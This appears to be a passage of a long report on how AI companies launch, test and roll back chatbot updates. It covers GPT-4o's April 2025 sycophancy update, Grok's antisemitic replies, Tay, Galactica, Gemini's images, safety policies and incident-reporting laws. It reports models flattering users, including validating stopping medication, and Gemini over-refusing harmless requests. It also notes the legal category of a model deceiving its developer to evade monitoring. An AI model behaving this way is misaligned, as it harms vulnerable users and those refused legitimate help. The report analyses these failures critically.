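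A limit on conversation length makes a canary release less informative. If nobody in the first cohort can go beyond five turns, the company learns nothing about how the model behaves in longer conversations. Before raising the limit for everyone, the company should raise it for a random group of users and compare them with users still on the old limit.

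## How are launch decisions made when warning signs conflict and rivals are close?

After a careful comparison on real users, a developer still has to weigh the results against test scores, testers' opinions and the drawbacks of waiting. In April 2025, OpenAI had conflicting evidence about an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update did well in automated tests and users preferred it, but some of the company's own experts had doubts. OpenAI launched the update and began withdrawing it within four days.

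### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. For each one, engineers tried many small training changes separately, then combined the promising ones in a single model. In this update, OpenAI wanted to make better use of users' feedback, memory and newer data. It believes the changes, including the new reward based on users' ratings, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

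Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply two points above a flattering one, and users' ratings score the flattering reply three points higher. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the frank reply wins, 1.6 points to 0.6. At 50%, the flattering reply wins, 1.5 to 1. The two tie at 40%, so a moderate change in the weights can reverse which reply training favors.

OpenAI then checked the combined model in four ways.

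| Check | Result or limitation |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | Mostly about harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users liked the new version |

None of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The company's published guidelines for its models already discouraged it, and OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

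OpenAI's leaders had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because a few testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI writes that they launched it because of positive signals from users who had tried it, and the company now calls the decision "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said people in the A/B test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. Three employees said this team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. But OpenAI's account says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts could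 be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing, but they give different impressions of how clear the warning was.

A warning had also come from outside the company in March, when Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, the company's investigators were searching for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

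### Why users' approval hid the fault

An A/B test can detect only what it measures. OpenAI's test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. If people like being flattered, all of these can improve as the model becomes more flattering.

Suppose 5% of the old version's replies are flattering, compared with 15% of the new version's. If users approve of 80% of flattering replies and 70% of the others, approval rises from 70.5% to 71.5%. With about 32,000 ratings on each version, the company would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant improvement in approval, and more ratings would only increase its confidence. Random assignment of users would work equally well if the company measured flattery directly, and an accurate grader could detect the increase from 5% to 15% with about 140 replies from each version.

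OpenAI had also trained the model on the same kind of ratings it used in the A/B test, so a good score showed that the training had worked but gave little independent evidence that the model was better for people. Ratings also come too early to record some harms. Someone who is told that stopping their medication is brave may press thumbs-up and fall ill weeks later. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists support for stopping medication among the replies that users reported after the launch.

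Daily return is no better as a sign of welfare. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people as they used ChatGPT for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, but a company still can't assume that a higher return rate means users are better off.

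Users liked the update in the test but complained about it as soon as it was public. This can happen because an average can rise while a minority strongly dislikes the change, and the people who complain in public are not a random sample. Test users also usually don't know that they have a new version. After the launch, people could compare answers and see that ChatGPT was flattering everyone.

### What OpenAI promised and what it has done

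In its first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised a choice of personalities and more testing by users before launches. Its longer account added these commitments:

- Test for sycophancy before deployment.
- Treat personality, deception and other behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B test looks good.
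- Give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes add an early trial for volunteers.
- Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI has kept the promise about personalities, and some evidence suggests that the models improved. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford and the organisation Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

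Before release, OpenAI now checks for replies that encourage emotional reliance, which it did not do systematically in April 2025. However, its replay failed to predict the sharp rise in such replies with GPT-5.4.

The promise to block launches is the hardest to check, because a company has little reason to announce a launch it has abandoned. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra by several weeks in 2026 over cybersecurity, but it already treated cybersecurity as a possible reason to hold back a model before the sycophancy incident. The delay therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would do if testers again disliked the manner of a popular update.

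The commercial incentives also remained. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He said the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company looks at whether people return, because repeat use shows that ChatGPT is useful.

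Turley's message is good evidence of pressure in October, but it came six months after the April GPT-4o update. In its account of that launch, OpenAI gives users' approval as the reason and does not mention rivals. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a company that needed growth to justify its valuation, which makes it plausible that competition made the usage figures more persuasive. Their account does not establish that anyone launched the update to beat a competitor.

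### Launch dates and shorter tests

Microsoft had apparently overlooked the early complaint about Sydney, so its leaders may not have known about the chatbot's hostility when they launched Bing Chat in February 2023. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi's justification: "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." Mehdi argued that Microsoft had to test the product with people.

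Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, a day before Microsoft's event. The timing strongly suggests that each company was watching the other, but their releases differed. Google gave Bard to selected testers first and did not open it to the public until March. Competition can explain why both companies hurried their announcements, but Microsoft could still choose how many people to include at first.

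In 2024, OpenAI's safety staff compressed their evaluations of the original GPT-4o into a single week to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders, according to a Washington Post investigation carried by the Sun Journal that July. OpenAI had just introduced its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for testing whether new models could help cause catastrophes. Employees had received invitations to a launch party before the tests began.

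Many of the employees who objected expected the model to pass, so their complaint was mainly about the process. A member of the preparedness team acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete the tests. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future. The employees blamed the launch date, which was a day before Google's annual developer conference. Competition may have influenced that choice, but the Post did not report why OpenAI's leaders made it.

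Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) relays a Financial Times report, based on eight people familiar with the matter, that testers had only days to test OpenAI's o3 model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 testers had six months, and that sources attributed the hurry to rivals such as Meta, Google and xAI. One tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* thought that more capable models called for more caution.

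OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The efficiency argument is reasonable for tests that software can run overnight, so the drop from six months to days overstates how much testing OpenAI lost. It is less convincing for work that needs people or further training. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had retrained only older, less capable models to see whether someone could draw out biological weapons skills. The evaluator METR also said it had "relatively little time" with o3, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*. Short outside tests have continued, and Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

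### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Companies could protect safety work from competitive pressure by committing in advance to stop under specified conditions. In December 2025, METR found that nine of twelve AI companies' safety policies included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. Some of these commitments had exceptions for competition.

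OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set thresholds for dangerous abilities in the company's models and the safeguards each threshold would require. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how the policy's treatment of rivals changed.

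| Version | Pausing and competition |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic would pause if it lacked the required safeguards. It might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe. |
| 2.0, October 2024 | It might lower safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. |
| 3.0, February 2026 | It no longer committed to pause. Some of the strictest safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry. |

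The 2024 exception was much broader than the original. It covered ordinary competitors, and Anthropic could have used it based on a forecast, before a competitor had released anything. If several companies have exceptions like this, one company's careless release can give all the others a reason to lower their safeguards.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the February rewrite. Its tests could not clearly establish whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also explicitly cited competition, arguing that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

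This argument depends on whether Anthropic makes the world safer by staying near the front. If it does, a long pause could leave the most advanced models to less careful companies. If its presence mainly speeds everyone up, the argument helps justify a race that Anthropic says is dangerous. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) takes the second view and accuses the company of recklessly trying to build AI that improves itself.

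Williams and Freund think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, but they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular public reports on risk. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi also appreciated the honesty but described the new policy as basically giving up on hard commitments. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but the clarification does not require it to pause.

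The argument about falling behind rivals is much weaker for ordinary chatbot updates. Limiting a new GPT-4o personality to a small share of users for another week would have delayed some possible growth in use, but OpenAI would have kept its place in AI research.

### Does a quick release make faults easier to fix?

The best argument for releasing early is that users quickly notice problems that tests miss. The company can then fix those problems while they are still small, and users get improvements sooner. OpenAI makes a similar argument in its account of the GPT-4o update, writing that real-world use helps it find subtle changes in tone or style.

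The record supports part of this. Users identified GPT-4o's sycophancy within two days, and OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night to reduce it before beginning the rollback. Bing's users also exposed its faults within days, and Microsoft soon introduced the turn limit.

But a company can learn from real users without giving all of them the update. OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so 1% of them would have been five million. That would have been more than enough to detect flattery this common, provided that the company measured it or took users' complaints seriously. The A/B test already included real users and its results were still misleading, so exposure alone wasn't sufficient.

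Quick fixes also depend on the harm being easy to see. OpenAI's leaders received the strange emails in March 2025, but the company did not release a default model that pushed back against delusions until August. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. Although these cases don't establish how often ChatGPT caused a crisis or which version was responsible, they show that serious problems could continue long after the conspicuous flattery had gone. The version OpenAI restored in April was also sycophantic.

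Delaying a launch also harms people when the new model is safer than the one they are using. While OpenAI tested GPT-5, people kept using GPT-4o. A company therefore has good reason to release a fix for a known harm sooner than a change meant to make its chatbot more appealing, even if both have passed the same tests.

### What has held under pressure

A company can still change a threshold it has set in advance, as Anthropic did in February 2026. On 10 February, it said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate an entry-level AI researcher's job, but that it was becoming harder to be confident of this. If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic's policy at the time would have required the company to argue in detail that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals. Two weeks later, a new policy replaced the threshold with a more demanding one, based on doubling the pace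 of AI progress.

In May 2025, the month it first put a stricter set of safeguards into force, Anthropic similarly narrowed its security standard by excluding more kinds of insiders from the threats its security had to withstand. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and there may have been good technical reasons for both changes. But a threshold gives less protection if the company can move it just as a model approaches it.

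Behaviour in conversations is easier to define than the ability to automate research. A company can set a maximum acceptable rate of flattering replies beforehand and count them in a canary release, although someone first has to think of measuring flattery. For faults that nobody has listed, it could let uneasy testers hold a release at its current stage until colleagues have built a test for their concern. With GPT-4o, OpenAI would then have measured sycophancy before the launch rather than after it.

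As another sensible precaution, OpenAI's preparedness team and company leaders agreed in 2024 that if the rushed tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This made it easier to act on a bad result, because the launch could still go ahead on the planned day.

Bloomberg Businessweek describes a case in which leaders accepted a delay. In February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team worried that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help people make biological weapons. The model was days from release, and the company was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion. Staff offered to finish the extra tests in 72 hours without sleep, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told them to take longer. After almost a week, a delay Amodei called "painful", they concluded that the model was less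 capable than they had feared.

In that case the safety team's warning changed the schedule by only about a week, and the model then passed its tests. Amodei has also told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it was unsure about safety. Both stories rely heavily on Amodei's account. Anthropic's decision not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public is better documented.

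In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei acknowledged that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He argued that six weeks is substantial when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory.

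The company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, closed 15.9% higher that day. Other news may have affected the price, and one day's trading can't show how investors would react to a longer pause or a loss of customers.

Critics thought the announcement was too modest. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called it a step in the right direction but argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that Amodei also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days.

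In each case, the company's leaders agreed to the delay. None of these delays is an example of a safety lead stopping a launch that the chief executive wanted, which is when that power would matter most. When OpenAI's leaders disagreed with their testers about GPT-4o in April 2025, the testers had no veto. OpenAI's group for reviewing catastrophic risks was also described in 2024 as advisory. By contrast, the safety board of rofecoxib's APPROVe trial recommended stopping the trial while the drug was still earning Merck billions of dollars a year.

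## How quickly can a model be rolled back, and what remains afterwards?

Once a company decides that a release is harmful, it can usually stop much of the harm within hours. Returning every user to the old version can take a day or more, and some effects remain even then. In most documented cases, though, companies took longer to notice a fault or decide what to do about it than to reverse it.

### Four ways to reverse a release

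The fastest response is to switch off the faulty feature, such as image generation. With a feature flag this takes seconds, and it works even when nobody knows the cause. But users lose the feature, and some faults, such as a problem with the chatbot's tone, don't belong to a feature that can be switched off.

Editing the system prompt takes minutes or hours. OpenAI did this late on Sunday 27 April 2025, the night before it began restoring the previous GPT-4o. Such an edit can make a model flatter people less, but it doesn't change the weights that favour flattery. A prompt written in a hurry is also a new release that nobody has tested properly.

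Sending users back to the old model removes the faulty weights from use. This can take from minutes to more than a day, depending mostly on how many machines still have the old model loaded.

A company that has no good version to go back to needs to retrain its model, which takes weeks or months. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was also sycophantic, and it remained ChatGPT's default model until GPT-5 replaced it more than three months later.

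### What slows a rollback down

Suppose a chatbot runs on 1,000 servers, all using the new version, and needs 980 of them at busy times. Engineers can take only 20 out of service at once to load the old weights and check that they work. If each batch takes half an hour, the rollback takes 50 batches, or 25 hours. With 100 servers to spare, it would take five hours.

During a 1% canary on about 1,000 servers, about 990 still run the old version. To roll back, engineers only have to redirect the canary's users to those servers, which adds about 1% to their load. Rollback is therefore much faster early in a staged rollout. A company loses this advantage if it converts its last old servers as soon as a release reaches everyone, which is also when a fault would affect the most people.

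OpenAI's full rollback in April 2025 took about 24 hours. The company said it needed this time to keep the service stable and avoid new problems, and did not mention a shortage of servers. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back overnight and that paying users were due to follow later that day.

Losing cached work adds to the load. A chatbot service stores some of the work it has done on each conversation so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again at every turn. The old model can't use work stored by the new one, so after a rollback it has to process every open conversation from the beginning. Changing the system prompt has a similar effect, because the prompt comes before everything else. The company could move only new conversations to the old version, but people in long conversations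 would then stay on the faulty one.

A company may also run its model on several kinds of hardware. Claude runs on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and InfoQ notes that engineers have to check any infrastructure change on all of them. Anthropic began fixing its 2025 routing fault on 4 September, but according to FAUN.dev's *Anthropic unveils three infrastructure bugs behind Claude's performance issues*, the fix was not complete on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, until 18 September.

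Finally, other software depends on the model. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied 5,139 public code changes by developers moving away from models that companies had retired or planned to retire. Some replacement models rejected settings that the old ones had accepted, so developers had to change more than the model's name to get their applications working again. A rollback can cause the same problem for anyone who has already adapted their prompts and tools to the new model.

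### Restoring the whole configuration

Alenezi divides a system's configuration into six parts: its code, data, rules for transforming the data, model weights, prompt and computing environment. Engineers have to restore all six to reproduce how the system behaved on a given day.

If a release changes all six parts, and each can be old or new, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The company has probably tested only two, all old and all new. Restoring the weights alone produces one of the other 62. Knight Capital lost much of its money while running an untested mixture of this kind.

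Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, writes that a complete recovery package might include the old configuration, tool versions, feature flag settings, traffic routing, and any steps needed to make stored memories readable by the old version. Lonkar also recommends treating rollback as a tested procedure. These recommendations are sensible, but the paper does not test them, since its only experiment is a simulation of its statistical rules.

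Unless a company rehearses a rollback, it won't find out whether its backup works until an emergency. An easy way to rehearse is to reverse a healthy release while it is still at the canary stage and time the process. The company can then replay saved conversations through the restored version to check that it behaves as it did before the release.

### Grok, July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies publicly when people mention it in posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

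According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company updated code upstream of Grok at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and the update unexpectedly restored obsolete instructions. Grok was instructed not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging.

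xAI staff saw Grok's bad replies the next morning and began to investigate. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, which puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m. If staff first saw the replies between 6 a.m. and noon, Grok kept posting for another three to nine hours. xAI could have disabled it before looking for the cause.

Engineers experimented with the instructions to identify the harmful lines. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to favour engaging replies over its values and to repeat hateful views already in a thread. Engadget also reports that some replies contained Nazi references nobody had asked for. xAI's explanation fits those replies less well.

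xAI blamed the instructions and not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. If that is right, going back to older weights would not have helped, because the older model would have received the same instructions.

xAI removed the obsolete code, restructured the system and published a new system prompt. The new prompt still told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, provided that they were well supported. The Decoder called xAI's explanation "a flimsy excuse" and traced the problem to Musk's efforts to give Grok his own political outlook. Even if the obsolete code returned by accident, someone at xAI had once written those instructions on purpose.

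### Tay, Galactica and Gemini's images

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from people on Twitter, on 23 March 2016. It suspended Tay 16 hours later, after users got it to post racist and sexist messages. A week later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during a test. Tay got stuck repeating one message several times a second in the feeds of more than 200,000 followers, and Microsoft shut it down again. Companies therefore also need a way to prevent a withdrawn version from being put back online by mistake.

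In November 2022, Meta opened a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers. Scientists soon showed that it wrote convincing nonsense with invented references. Meta closed the demonstration after about two days, but people could still download the model's weights.

Google's Gemini chatbot began generating images of people in early February 2024. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explains that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests that clearly should not show a range, such as those about particular historical settings. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reports that Google paused the feature after outside critics, including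 Musk, complained about misleading images of historical figures. Google switched off only images of people, so the rest of Gemini kept working.

### Slow detection or slow reversal?

In the table, recognition means the point when the company knew something was wrong, even if it had not yet found the cause. Where only the total is known, it appears in brackets.

| Release | Release to recognition | Recognition to reversal | Who noticed first |
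|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Unknown | Unknown (16 hours in all) | Unknown |
| Galactica demonstration, 2022 | Unknown | Unknown (about 2 days in all) | Outside scientists |
| Gemini's images of people, 2024 | About 3 weeks | Days at most | Outside critics |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | 3 days | About 2 days, with a prompt edit the first night | Users, though some testers were uneasy before launch |
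| Grok, July 2025 | 7–13 hours | 3–9 hours | Unknown |
| Claude, requests sent to the wrong servers, 2025 | 3–4 weeks | About 1 week for the first fix, 3 weeks on Bedrock | Users |
| Claude, wrong server setting, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown (8 days in all) | Unknown |
| Claude, compiler bug, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown (9–18 days in all) | Users |
| Claude Code, less reasoning by default, 2026 | Days | About a month | Users |
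| Claude Code, reasoning discarded, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown (15 days in all) | Users |
| Claude Code, short replies, 2026 | Up to 4 days | Almost immediate | Anthropic's tests, which it ran because of users' complaints |

Detection took longer than reversal in four of the six cases where both times are known at least roughly. For Grok, either could have taken longer. Reversal took longer for Claude Code's lower reasoning setting, which Anthropic kept for about a month after users began complaining.

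Anthropic's 2025 faults were slow to fix partly because nobody could reverse a change before working out which one had caused the problem. A company could speed up this search by switching some of the users who complain back to a complete earlier configuration. If their problems stop, the cause is something that has changed since that configuration.

These cases are not typical releases, because companies publish explanations when a fault has embarrassed them, and problems that a canary release catches within an hour rarely become public. Still, cutting OpenAI's 24-hour rollback to one hour would have saved less than a day, while Anthropic could have saved weeks by noticing the routing fault sooner. Fast rollback matters more when a chatbot posts in public or uses tools, because it can do a lot of damage within hours.

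### What a rollback leaves behind

Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets in its 16 hours online. Microsoft could delete them, but not the copies people had saved. A hateful Grok reply left in place could also influence its next one, because Grok reads the thread it is replying to. Private conversations that continue after a rollback carry the same risk.

People may also have acted on what the chatbot told them. In the medicine example, restoring the old version does not help the people who had the roughly 230 harmful conversations. But the company knows which accounts were involved, so it can send those users a correction and urge them to speak to a doctor.

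Work that a faulty model has already done also remains after a rollback. Programs that people wrote with Claude Code in March and April 2026 did not improve when Anthropic fixed the tool. Fortune (2026) reported that security professionals had warned of dangerously poor code and that some users had cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits as partial compensation, but some users said they still didn't trust the company's explanation.

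Memory can also carry a fault into the restored version, for example if a sycophantic model saved a note that a user is "a visionary whose family doesn't understand him". Lonkar suggests restoring a snapshot of the memory from before the release, but this would also erase useful notes, such as a new allergy. If each note records which version wrote it, the company can set aside and check only the suspect ones.

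Agents that use tools can cause the most lasting damage. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup and may be able to recover a mistaken payment, but it can't undo an email once someone has read it. Lonkar recommends identifying irreversible actions before an agent goes live and controlling them more strictly, for example by requiring a person's approval. During a canary, this would let the company see what a new agent was trying to do without having to deal with the consequences.

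### When the withdrawal causes harm

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers only (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed an emotional bond with GPT-4o, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One person called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". Many objected to having no choice, and Lai argues that this turned private disappointment into collective protest. The evidence for this argument is limited because the posts came from only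 381 accounts and the study could not test what caused the protest.

Users who chose the restored GPT-4o did not always get their answers from it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), which examined 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, recounts that OpenAI's rerouting of sensitive conversations applied regardless of which model the user had chosen.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models offered more warmth and control over style, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Of the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025, 0.1% would be 500,000 people. If the percentage includes free users, who could not choose GPT-4o, the share among those who could was higher. Business and education customers kept GPT-4o in customised versions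 of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

A 2026 study led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School examined whether such changes cause something like grief. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that the researchers compared 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. These were ChatGPT's move to GPT-5 and the companion app Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors.

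| | Negative posts before | Negative posts after | Mentions of mental health among posts about losing an attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | 13% | 38% | About 20% |
| ChatGPT, August 2025 | 20% | 33% | About 15% |

The team also surveyed Replika users and ran controlled experiments. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reports that Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, and that they expected to mourn only a pet more. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed, which suggests they were describing more than annoyance at a worse product. ChatGPT users, by contrast, felt less close to it than to any of the people in their lives.

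The Reddit results show that the updates upset some people, but not how many of ChatGPT's users were affected or how badly. People who post about a chatbot are probably more attached to it than most users, and using the word "depressed" in a post doesn't mean the writer has clinical depression. Some of the negative posts about GPT-5 may also have been about its performance.

Even so, companies have done little to prepare people for these losses. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) found that no platform had deliberately designed how such relationships should end.

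### Should old versions stay available?

Longer notice seems to help developers. Kim estimates that 82% of code changes replacing a retired model came after the model was shut down. The figure was 89% for Anthropic's models, which were retired with 60 to 114 days' notice, and 13% for an OpenAI service retired with a year's notice. Moving off that service required rewriting code, which may have encouraged people to plan ahead, so notice may not explain the whole difference. A late change doesn't always mean an application was broken, since some applications were probably not in active use.

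Developers can partly protect themselves by using a snapshot, a dated version that does not change, instead of a general name that the company can switch to a newer model. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found that all nine providers they studied offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list of which version each general name currently referred to. Some versions also have no snapshot. Wu reports that OpenAI never published one for the later GPT-4o that ChatGPT users knew, and removed developers' access to that version on 17 February 2026.

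The case against keeping old versions is strongest when they are harmful. GPT-4o validated people too readily, and the people it was harming may have been among those who most wanted to keep it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern. This is a good reason not to let protests decide whether a model is kept, but it doesn't justify dismissing everyone who complains, because many people had practical uses for GPT-4o.

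A company should always keep the previous version ready for its own use, since it can't roll back without one. Whether to let users choose that version is a separate decision. If the old model is merely less capable, the company can offer it for several months with a firm end date, although it will have to pay for the servers and keep fixing safety problems. If the old model encourages delusions or self-harm, the company should withdraw it quickly, explain why, and direct distressed people to human help.

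Moving only sensitive conversations to a safer model, as OpenAI did, is a compromise. Users keep the old model for tasks like writing stories or planning a business, but the chatbot's manner changes in the middle of an emotional conversation, when they may find the change hardest to bear.

Finding a fault early makes this choice easier. The flattering update of April 2025 was available for about five days, so few people can have come to depend on it, and OpenAI could remove it without a protest on the scale of #keep4o.

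## Who outside the company can see the warning signs or order a halt?

In nearly all the cases so far, the company that released a chatbot monitored it for problems and decided when to withdraw it. Outsiders now have some oversight. The European Union and California require AI developers to report certain serious incidents, the European Commission can restrict or recall a model, and independent evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. But most of these arrangements target catastrophes, and they would probably have missed GPT-4o's sycophancy.

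### What developers have to report

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These developers must report serious incidents without undue delay. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets specific deadlines for these reports. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

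The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) sets its threshold ten times as high, at 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mostly follows California's law but gives developers less time, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the fines in both states.

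| | EU AI Act and code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
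| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, which means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.
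- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that New York and Illinois use the same definition. An earlier version of California's bill was broader. *SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) explains that legislators limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, to meet opponents' concerns. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million.

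GPT-4o's sycophantic update came out before any of these duties applied. Under California's present rules, OpenAI would still not have had to report it. GPT-4o was probably trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and flattering users is different from deceiving the developer. If a user had died after following the chatbot's advice, OpenAI would have had to report the death only if the state accepted that the company had lost control of the model.

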